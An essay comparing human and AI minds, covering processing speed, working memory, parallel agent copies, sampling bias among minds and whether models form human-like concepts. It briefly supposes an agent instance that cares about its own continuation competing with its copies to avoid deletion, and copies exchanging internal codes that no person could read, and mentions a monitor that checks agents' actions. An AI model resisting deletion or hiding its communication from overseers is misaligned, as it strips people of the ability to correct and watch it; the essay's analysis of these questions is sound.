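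Signals in computers travel at around 100 million metres per second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). They could cover 2,000 kilometres in the roughly 20 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from a person's toe to their brain, so one AI system can occupy several buildings. But a language model doesn't think a million times faster than a person, because it needs billions of operations to produce each token.

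Working memory is the information a person can hold in mind and use at once. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed decades of experiments and estimated its capacity at about four chunks, though individual adults range from about two to six. A chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, so "BBC" is one chunk for most British people and three for someone who has never heard of it. Higher estimates, such as the famous figure of seven, include items that people have grouped or silently repeated. Practice improves the grouping more than the capacity. Around 1980, a student known as SF learned over about 20 months to repeat back 79 digits, largely by treating them as running times, but he could still repeat back only about six letters. Psychologists disagree about what causes the limit.

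Several current language models can take in a million tokens at once, which is longer than *War and Peace*. This text, called the context window, is more like an open book than like working memory, because the model has access to every word but may not use it well. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that the models of the time answered questions better when the relevant passage was at the start or end of a long input than in the middle. So comparing a million tokens with the four chunks of human working memory doesn't show that a model holds 250,000 times as much in mind.

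People also act slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. In their first example, an expert typist produces two words a second, at five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. When Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, he spent about 5.5 seconds looking at it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second.

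The speeds at which people take in or produce information span a small range. A record holder who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and an ordinary typist at 50 words a minute produces about 4. If a language model writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, it produces about 400 bits per second by the same measure.

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table lists 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. These differ mostly because the calculations use different amounts of the surrounding text to predict what comes next. The figure of 10 also leaves out everything that doesn't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that which key a person presses counts as information, but how hard they press it doesn't.

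The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", Case Western Reserve University reports, but he thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits per second. It assumes 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second. But this treats every combination of positions as equally likely, when knees and hips mostly move together. Zheng and Meister avoid the same mistake by not counting all the keys on the typist's keyboard. Sauerbrei's objection is better, and it means that the figure of 10 bits per second applies only to deliberate action.

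A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The largest healthy adult brains are rarely twice the size of the smallest, and size is only weakly related to test scores. Brain growth is restricted because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. AI developers also face limits of cost and electricity, but they choose how many weights a network has, and have built networks with anywhere from a few dozen weights to more than a trillion.

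### Learning, attention and a single life

People learn while they think, because brain activity keeps changing the connections between neurons. Stephen Wolfram (2025), in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, points out that current language models learn first and think later. Because a model's weights stay fixed after training, developers either let it keep written notes that it can read in later conversations or train a new version.

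Learning varies more among people than the other features on this list. After a surgeon removed parts of both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Henry Molaison could hold a conversation but formed almost no lasting memories of events. He still improved at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A chatbot with fixed weights is somewhat like him, but it doesn't keep new skills either.

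Healthy people also have trouble doing two demanding things at once. Zheng and Meister note that chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although anyone who could consider them all at once would have a huge advantage. Listeners at a party follow one conversation and miss the rest. A few people may be partial exceptions. In a 2010 study, 5 of 200 people could drive in a simulator while doing a hard memory task by phone without getting worse at either.

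Zheng and Meister trace the limit of one train of thought at a time to early animals that steered by smell. Such an animal was in one place and could move in only one direction at a time, so its brain had to settle on one decision. Wolfram gives much the same explanation. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and it doesn't explain why people also plan one thought at a time, since planning moves no muscles. In Scientific American, Meister called the cause "a deep mystery". He added that a thousand parallel thoughts would shrink the gap between what people take in and what they use, by his figures from a factor of 100 million to one of 100,000.

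Companies now run very large numbers of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps. Aditya Soni of Reuters reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked each action before an agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

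Each agent still produced one token after another, so it doesn't follow that one mind was having 30,000 thoughts. Wolfram distinguishes a society, which has many threads of experience because it has many members, from a "multiway mind", whose own thoughts would branch and merge. The agents look more like the society. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, nine parallel agents shared their findings through a common forum, as human researchers might. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two people closed 23% in a week. The agents worked more than 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people.

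A person also has no copies or saved versions, because memories and skills are part of living tissue that nobody can read out and rebuild. Surgeons can briefly pause a brain, though. For some heart operations, they cool the patient to around 20°C and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity stops for perhaps half an hour. Patients usually wake with their memories intact. An operator can pause a language model for a week, but nobody has done this with a brain, and nobody can return a patient to last month's state. Engineers can also merge neural networks by averaging their weights, though this works mainly for networks that began as copies of the same one.

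People can't edit their own brains directly. They can practise, take drugs or have surgery, but nobody can find the connections that hold one belief and reset them. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues did something like this to a language model, adjusting one layer so that it answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

For now, people do most of this editing. Claude, Anthropic's model, leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, by the company's own ratings, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it worked fully autonomously in none of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) covers a review in which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by one of Anthropic's founders, METR concluded that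 AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. When a model helps, it usually helps build its successor rather than modify itself.

### More of the same, or a different kind of mind?

Changing some of these features might only make a mind faster or larger, while changing others might make it a different kind of mind. One rough test is whether a single person could get the same result with enough time and paper. A person who types at 10 bits per second will eventually finish whatever a model writes at 400 bits per second, so by this test a higher output rate only makes a mind faster.

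Speed can also determine whether a task is possible. Wolfram says that people learned to fly helicopters but could not control quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the control. A pilot cannot take extra time to react while the aircraft is falling. But a person could presumably control a simulated quadcopter that moved slowly enough, so this too is a difference of quantity.

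Size is harder to classify. Wolfram notes that language with endlessly recombinable words seems possible with about 100 billion neurons but not with the 100 million or so he attributes to a cat, which actually has about 250 million in its cerebral cortex alone. Because artificial networks have passed a series of thresholds as they grew, he infers that more neurons might bring further abilities. But an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, and no known language of this kind. Nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, so their arrangement matters as well as their number.

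Wolfram expects that a bigger brain with the same layout would give us more of the abilities we already have. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might handle millions. Its owner could say things faster, with less need to nest one phrase inside another, but would take longer to learn the language and find it harder to adjust shades of meaning. With more working memory, the owner could also follow more deeply nested phrases. The owner would still have a single stream of thought, because a mind with many streams at once would need a different design.

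Wolfram adds that higher abstractions mostly don't feel different in structure once he understands them. But he can report only on abstractions his brain could grasp, so this is weak evidence about the rest. His wider argument also relies on his unproven principle that almost all systems above a low threshold can perform equally sophisticated computations.

Copying, resetting and merging are the best candidates for a difference in kind between humans and AI systems, because a person couldn't do them even with a thousand years and plenty of paper. She couldn't hold two incompatible opinions in two separate lives, or go back to being the person she was on Monday. Continuous learning and direct editing are intermediate cases, since the amnesia patient Henry Molaison lacked much of the ability to learn continuously, and psychiatric drugs are a crude form of direct editing.

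A long list of such features doesn't show that humans are a small cluster among possible minds. Copying, pausing, resetting, editing and running in parallel all follow largely from the fact that a computer can store a program as data and read it back exactly, so counting them separately counts that fact five times. We could also list just as many things that chatbots and people share, such as answering questions in English and knowing the capital of France. The list does identify more features, such as the number of running copies, that we can't learn about from the differences between humans.

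### A thousand copies that disagree

Suppose an AI agent has been buying supplies for a company for a year. On Monday it promises to pay a small manufacturer £10,000 by Friday. On Tuesday the company makes a thousand copies of the agent, each with all its records, and sends each one to investigate a different part of the market. By Thursday, 600 copies think the manufacturer is honest and 400 think it is a fraud.

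All thousand instances remember making the promise. When a person remembers doing something, she can normally assume that she did it and that nobody else remembers it from the inside. The second assumption is false for these instances, and the first depends on whether an instance created on Tuesday is the agent that made the promise on Monday. In 1970 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used the term "quasi-memory" for a state that is like a memory, except that having one doesn't guarantee that the experience was yours.

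The instances' agreement about Monday is also very weak evidence. If the original agent had a 10% chance of recording the price wrongly, the chance that all thousand are wrong is still 10%, because they all inherited the same record. Their vote on the manufacturer is better evidence, since they have read different things since Tuesday, but they still share their training and a year of habits. If the correlation between any two instances' errors is *r*, then *n* instances provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand instances are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

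If every instance keeps the promise, the manufacturer gets £10 million, but if each expects another to pay, it gets nothing. We usually assume that a promise passes to exactly one future person. Here, a promise to do something once needs only one instance to carry it out, while a promise to *refrain* from something, such as revealing a secret, has to bind all thousand. Permissions also multiply, so an agent authorised to spend £50,000 becomes a group that could spend £50 million. The agent's memory of its promise doesn't solve these problems, but companies already solve similar ones among their employees with shared accounts and named signatories.

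Suppose the company says on Tuesday, before copying the agent, that it will keep one instance on Friday and delete the others. A person in the agent's position would want to know whether she would survive. She would be assuming that she had one future self, but the agent will have a thousand equally good candidates. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that what matters in survival is that someone continues your memories, character and aims, whether or not they are strictly you. On his view, the agent loses little if one instance remains. By Thursday that is less clear, because each instance has learned things and formed opinions that would be lost if it were deleted. An instance that cares about its own continuation would then have a reason to compete with the other 999, while one that cares only about buying good supplies might not mind which of them remains.

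The company can't simply merge them all on Friday either. It could combine their records, but the merged agent would then remember deciding at noon on Thursday both that the manufacturer was honest and that it was a fraud. People often change their minds, but they remember which opinion came first. The merged agent couldn't put its two opinions in order this way.

An operator can already create a small version of this case by copying the transcript of a long task and continuing it twice. Most parallel agents are less puzzling because, although they share weights, they start on separate tasks and don't remember a year of promises.

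### Human thinking without human limits

A defender of the near-human view can accept all of this and reply that a system may lack our limits and still think as we do. Uploads make this reply persuasive. If someone made a perfect upload of Feynman and ran a thousand copies, the copies could disagree, merge badly and argue over a promise, and each might still count by talking to himself. So none of these features shows by itself that a mind thinks in an unfamiliar way.

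Language models also follow human habits that their situation doesn't require. Chatbots have sometimes promised to work on a request and report back the next day, even though they wouldn't run again until the user sent another message. People write such sentences because they need time and have other things to do. The models learned to write them too, though they don't have the same need.

That example also suggests how the habits might weaken. People deliberate before an important decision partly because they can't take it back. An agent that could save its state, try both options in a simulation and keep the better result would have less need to deliberate, and reinforcement learning might train the habit away. Even an upload might come to think differently after years of making decisions this way.

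Researchers could test the reply by comparing two versions of the same model. One would work under something like human conditions, as a single instance with a short context window and no way to undo a step. The other could copy itself, restart from saved states and use a very long context window. If the second version solved problems by the same methods, only faster, that would support the near-human view. If it came to rely on methods that people couldn't follow even with every step written out and presented slowly, that would count against the view.

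How copies communicate would be further evidence. The nine agents in Anthropic's project used a forum, so a person could read their messages. If copies with a shared goal instead began to exchange internal codes, and no translation into words preserved enough for a person or an unrelated model to use, it would be hard to argue that the copies were thinking in human patterns.

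## What can be inferred from a biased sample of minds

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* predicted from more than two million replies to a postal poll that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken many of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, which over-represented richer voters. According to *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, George Gallup predicted the election correctly with a sample a thousandth of the size. He also predicted the magazine's forecast to within 1%, because he knew which kinds of voters it was polling.

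A selection effect is a bias that arises when what cases are like affects how likely we are to observe them. Eight billion human minds are a much bigger sample than the magazine's, but four sources of bias affect what we can infer from them about other minds.

Human minds are a biased sample partly because people share ancestors. They inherit nearly the same genes for building a brain, so studying a second person teaches us less about minds in general than studying a mind with a separate origin would.

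Survival also biases the sample. Animals whose minds could not keep their bodies alive left no descendants, so the minds that remain have drives, such as fear, that a mind without a body might not need. Life on other planets would probably have the same bias. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so aliens that evolved may share our selfishness and hunger for power. If so, even a fair sample of the galaxy's evolved minds would be a poor guide to the minds engineers could design.

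The sample is also biased because only some minds can ask how typical they are. Even if most minds in the universe were like those of fish, any mind that asked this question would be unlike a fish's.

Scientists have much better access to some minds than to others. They mostly study people who can follow instructions, report what they notice and consent to take part. Babies and animals are harder to study, and a disconnected hemisphere can't report anything. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a man who fishes with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The *Literary Digest* poll had a similar problem because voters who returned its ballots differed from those who threw them away.

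### What eight billion people are worth

Suppose we want to estimate the average of some trait, such as curiosity, across minds of every lineage. Two people's scores will be correlated because both reflect whatever is peculiar to the human lineage. If each score has variance V and any two have correlation r, the average of n scores has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent scores has variance V/m. These are equal when

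m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the formula that applied to the thousand copies of the purchasing agent. Statisticians call m the effective sample size.

With an illustrative r of 0.9, a sample of ten people is worth 1.10 independent cases, and a sample of all eight billion is worth only 1.11. Averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each person but not what everyone shares, so the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients at a medical practice are identical and measuring more than one adds nothing.

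*Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* describes r as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. For minds, the groups would be separate lineages. Nobody has measured r for minds, and we couldn't do it by studying only people, because we would need data from several lineages.

The value of r also depends on how much people vary compared with minds in general, which is the question in dispute. This table assumes that every lineage varies internally as much as ours.

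| r | Independent cases that 8 billion people are worth | Spread (standard deviation) of all minds, compared with that of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.05 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 10 times |

The formula can't show whether humanity is a tiny sample of possible minds, because people will choose r to fit what they already believe. Someone who holds the small-cluster view will choose a high r and conclude that it is, while someone who thinks people are about as varied as minds can be will choose a low r.

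The formula also applies only to estimating an average, as *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) points out. The paper proposes another measure, which adds up the share of each case's variance that the other cases don't predict. When r is 0.9, that share is about a tenth, so the same eight billion people count as about 800 million cases. We can therefore learn a great deal from people about how humans vary, even if they count as little more than one case for estimating the average mind.

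Biologists have a similar problem when they compare related species. In *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, Ané (2008) assumed that traits drift at random as species evolve, and calculated that 49 mammal species were worth only about six independent cases for estimating a trait of their common ancestor. Adding more species can't raise that number above a limit set by the earliest branches of the family tree. But 15 species gave nearly as good an estimate as all 49, because they came from branches that had split early. For the same reason, a study of minds would gain more from one distantly related species than from another billion people.

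### Claims that survive the bias

The minimum holds despite all four biases, because it doesn't depend on how we found the minds we compare, but we can't reliably estimate the total spread. Common descent, survival and limited access all tend to reduce the sample's variety, so minds in general probably vary more than people do, but we can't tell how much more. People may also be unusually varied for a single lineage, since culture gives them such different experiences.

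Adding a second independent lineage wouldn't help much in estimating how widely lineages vary. Suppose we knew each lineage's average score on some trait, and such averages followed a bell curve across lineages. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between lineages would run from about 0.45 to 32 times our estimate.

A biased sample also gives weak support to claims about what is typical of possible minds. Nearly every animal avoids injury, but natural selection would produce that pattern even if most possible minds didn't care about injury. George Gallup could predict the error in the Literary Digest's 1936 election poll because he knew which voters it was missing. We can't estimate the error in our sample the same way, because nobody has a list of the minds it is missing.

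### Reasoning as if you were a random observer

The best argument for treating people as representative uses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you treat yourself as belonging to.

Suppose you think two hypotheses are equally likely. On the first, 90% of observers have human-like minds, and on the second, only 1% do. You then note that your mind is human-like. A random observer is 90 times as likely to find this on the first as on the second, so your odds in favor of the first hypothesis go from 1:1 to 90:1, a probability of almost 99%.

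*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) applies the same reasoning to echolocation, which bats and some other animals use to find their way by sound. If echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

The rule is attractive partly because most observers who follow it will be right. If the first hypothesis is true, the 90% of observers with human-like minds will favour it. If the second is true, the 99% with other kinds of mind will favour it, because an observer is about ten times as likely to have such a mind under the second hypothesis as under the first.

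But the result doesn't hold if the reference class includes only humans. Every member then has a human-like mind under both hypotheses, so finding that you have one leaves the odds even.

Bostrom argues against making the reference class too narrow. In his example, three people are in separate rooms. Either two have black beards and one has a white beard, or one has a black beard and two have white ones. If you are one of them and find that your beard is black, you should surely favour the first possibility by two to one. You get that answer only if your reference class includes people with white beards, so the class has to include some observers who are noticeably different from you.

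It is hard to say how different from us a mind can be and still belong to the reference class. A rock doesn't belong, since it observes nothing, but a chimpanzee, a Neanderthal or a superintelligent computer might. If the class includes only minds that can follow this argument, most of its members may be human-like in the relevant ways on either hypothesis, and the 90-to-1 result will shrink. Bostrom suspects that the choice of class will always be partly subjective. According to an abstract in the *Preprint archive*, a list of papers on such reasoning, we should consider ourselves typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. But we belong to many classes, including humans, primates and observers, and each gives a different answer.

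A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, makes the choice of reference class irrelevant. It favours hypotheses on which more observers are in a situation you couldn't tell apart from yours. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses both include 90 such observers, all human-like, but the first adds 10 other observers and the second adds 8,910. Human-like minds are 90% of the total on the first hypothesis and 1% on the second, but the number of observers in your situation is the same on both, so the hypotheses remain equally likely.

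This principle also has odd consequences. Shulman and Bostrom note that under it, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves would have to become certain that they live in one.

Even if we accept the 90-to-1 result, it applies only to observers who actually exist and gives no weight to possible minds that nobody ever makes. We also can't tell from it how strange the remaining 10% of observers are.

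### Octopuses and crows

Shulman and Bostrom mainly examine an argument, made by several writers, that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. But even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, just as it would if this happened almost everywhere. Our existence therefore doesn't show which is true, at least under the self-sampling assumption with a reference class of intelligent beings.

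Intelligence in animals outside our line of ancestry is better evidence, because we could have existed without it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

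Complex learning and tool use each evolved more than once, which makes it less likely that either required extraordinary luck. They may also be common among evolved minds elsewhere.

These animals are only partly independent cases, though. They live on the same planet as us, and their ancestors already had nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Eyes show how much a shared starting point can matter. Many lineages evolved very different eyes, but all of these eyes use opsins, a family of proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had. In slides on the same subject, Shulman allows that the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend. Observers might only ever exist on planets with that sort of luck.

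Ané's method can roughly estimate how much information an octopus adds to a sample of human minds. Suppose, using invented figures, that any two people have a correlation of 0.9, and a person and an octopus have a correlation of 0.5. Adding one octopus to eight billion people then raises the effective sample size from 1.11 to about 1.38.

The choice of animals is also biased, because out of millions of species, researchers single out octopuses and crows for doing things that people find clever. This matters a lot if we are asking what minds are usually like, but not if we are asking whether such abilities can evolve again, since one case is enough to show that. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a test of tool use is unlikely to show what difference that makes to its mind.

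### Imagined aliens and artificial minds

Djorgovski (2025) finds in *Imagining the Alien* that the aliens people imagine are mostly reflections of themselves, so imagining other minds may do little to fill the gaps in the sample. In 1835 a New York newspaper reported that furry humans with bat wings lived on the Moon. In the early twentieth century, the inventors Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had detected radio signals from Mars, and Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. They were listening at frequencies that can't get through the Earth's upper atmosphere.

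Djorgovski, an astronomer, suggests that people imagine aliens this way because life on Earth has shaped how they think, and that they may be unable to escape its influence. But most of his examples come from popular culture, so they may reflect what audiences like more than what people can imagine. He mentions a few writers, such as Stanisław Lem, whose aliens are nothing like us and may be incomprehensible. He also suggests that *Star Wars*, like fast food, may be popular because people want what is familiar.

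Djorgovski thinks people may already have made an "effectively alien intelligence" in the form of AI, and he expects that it may help us understand what extraterrestrial minds could be like. He calls it alien because its principles, materials and architecture are very different from a brain's. These differences are real, but he doesn't compare how AI systems and people think.

AI systems are a poor second sample of minds in one respect, because language models learn from human text. If a model thinks like a person, that is weak evidence that minds in general tend to do so, since the resemblance may come from the text. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so testing a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than testing one.

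Commercial selection also biases the sample of AI models. Developers abandon training runs that go badly, and companies have little reason to keep offering a model that customers find baffling, so most researchers can study only the models that remain.

Learning from human text makes models more like us, and commercial selection probably does too. Similarities between people and models are therefore weaker evidence about possible minds than they seem, while differences are stronger evidence because they persist despite these pressures toward similarity.

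The same filters do not bias the sample for the near-human view, which is about the minds people will actually build. Human text and customers' preferences help determine which minds get made, so today's commercial models are a reasonable sample of what the present process produces. They are a worse guide to models that companies keep for their own use or that developers will train in new ways.

A better second sample of possible minds would be a system with general abilities that learned without human data and that nobody selected for its appeal to customers. It would be much more independent of us than another chatbot. The Go programs that learned by self-play come close, but they can only play Go.

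## Whether AI systems form the same concepts as humans

A chatbot trained on human text will write about dogs, debts and jealousy much as people do, but we can't conclude from this that it has the same concepts, just as Feynman's steady count to 60 didn't show how he was counting. Researchers can, however, record every number a model computes, so they can study its internal workings far more easily than a brain's.

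When a network processes a word or a picture, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called its representation of the input. Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each relates items to one another. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the lists may differ in length, and the stitching experiments described earlier showed that even networks of the same design end up with differently rotated representations.

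### A comparison using nearest neighbours

Suppose two systems each place six animals along a line.

| Animal | Position in system A | Position in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 |
| Dolphin | 7 | 12 |
| Shark | 14 | 14 |
| Tuna | 15 | 15 |

In system A, the dolphin's two nearest neighbours are the cat and the wolf, as a zoologist might expect. In system B they are the shark and the tuna. The other five animals each have the same two neighbours in both systems, so the average overlap is five-sixths, or 83%.

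Part of the 83% score is due to chance. Each animal has five possible neighbours and we pick two, so unrelated systems would overlap by 40% on average. The score also doesn't measure how far apart the animals are. If we moved system B's three sea animals a million places to the right, every animal would keep the same neighbours and the score would still be 83%.

### Convergence among models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they represent between items become more alike. The researchers tested this by giving pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then checking whether pictures that were close together in the first model had captions that were close together in the second. The paper suggests that networks are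 approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and it names the idea after Plato, who thought that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. If this is right, capable minds tend to form the same concepts because they learn about the same world, which would support the near-human view even for systems that learn without human text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can look more alike by accident. They represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and some similarity measures give longer lists higher scores even when the networks are unrelated. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model therefore have 768 chances to match by luck.

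To correct for both, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search many times, and found the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. They treated this threshold as zero and rescaled the rest. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, similarity measured by centred kernel alignment, a common method that uses the similarities among all the items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For similarity based on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall layout,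 and they named this weaker claim after Aristotle. The correlations show how steadily similarity rises with ability, not how similar the models are, and 0.45 still indicates some relationship.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the other measure is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This score also rose with the models' size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

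They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two models put it at different distances. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

| Test | Credit kept if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score left | Link score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Strict | less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The low figures in the last row are weaker evidence against similarity than they seem, because the strict test gives almost no credit when distances differ by 10%. Two people who agreed which towns were close to each other and guessed the distances to within 10% would also fail it. But similarity also rose less with model size as the test got stricter, so larger models don't seem to be converging on the same exact distances.

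Convergence may also be coarser than a test on 1,024 images suggests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that with millions of items, vision and language models shared fewer of each item's few nearest neighbours, while agreement between two vision models or two language models held steady. Ten neighbours are roughly the closest 1% of 1,024 items but only the closest millionth of ten million, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that this narrowing causes at least part of the drop. Agreement was also stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items. So a vision model and a language model may both group beaches together but differ on which beaches are most alike.

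Even when models do agree, their agreement may not reflect the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent convergence may reflect spurious correlations. Chance can't explain all of it, since all 204 pairs scored above the shuffled-caption baseline. But people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, and some of the vision models had themselves been trained on captions. The models may therefore have converged on what humans notice. That would still support the near-human view of today's systems, but not the larger claim that any capable mind would end up with the same concepts.

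### Comparisons with people

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from a hammer, a dog and a cat treats the two animals as alike. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects, some made by people and some by two AI models from 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For people and for each model, the researchers found 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The models' dimensions matched the human ones well, and also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

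To measure how much of the structure in human judgments a model recovers, we need to know how predictable people's choices are. A random guess is right a third of the time. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues estimated from an earlier set of these judgments that even a perfect model could predict only about 67% of choices, because people disagree. A model that predicted 60% would therefore close about four-fifths of the gap between random guessing and a perfect model, and the remaining fifth would be a real difference from people.

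That calculation treats humanity as one average person. To find out whether a model falls within the human range, we would have to compare how far it is from the average with how far individual people are. A model could miss a fifth of the average pattern and still be closer to it than many people are.

Du and colleagues' dimensions also describe the models' answers, and a model could give the same answers as humans through an unfamiliar process. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a way to test the models' internal representations instead. The researchers extracted a representation of each concept from language models, used these to calculate which of three objects was the odd one out, and compared the results with more than 450,000 human judgments.

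Image models have shown clearer differences. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices with those of a network trained to classify photographs. People relied mostly on what objects are and what they are for, while the network relied much more on how they look. Training on language may narrow this gap. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), 63 people judged the similarity of 100 scenes and, separately, of 100 captions. Networks trained to convert a picture into a language model's representation of it explained these judgments better than networks trained to name categories.

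To compare language models with brains, researchers play or show sentences to people in a scanner, then use a model's codes for the same sentences to predict the brain's responses. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best models explained nearly all the predictable variation in one set of scans, though much less in other recordings. But in 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that some of these tests had put neighbouring sentences from one passage into both the training and the test data. Because brain activity changes slowly, a simple feature that encoded only closeness in time could beat the language models on such tests, so a high score on them is weak evidence of shared concepts.

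*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a useful prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and models are both approaching one picture of reality, larger and more competent models should resemble brains more. It would count against the hypothesis if they didn't. But a closer resemblance would be ambiguous evidence, because better models are also better at imitating the people whose brains are scanned.

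Any map that represents concepts as points may miss part of how humans judge similarity. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that these judgments break the rules of distance. In his best-known example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so two systems could match perfectly on a map even if only one of them made such asymmetric judgments.

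### What a model can put into words

A person can say she is thinking about oranges, but not how she recognised one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the model's internal activity would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the model's activity that a few of these directions can describe.

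When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active in the model's J-space just before it answered. When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared internally although the output never mentioned fruit. Concepts appeared more often when a model was told to ignore them than when they weren't mentioned, just as people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more.

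The J-space is small, with about 25 of its directions typically active at once, and these account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Only 6% or 7% of the model's internal code for a single concept lies inside it. Yet that small part controls what the model reports. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so only 5% of the time. With much of the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions well, but it failed almost completely on questions that needed two steps of silent reasoning.

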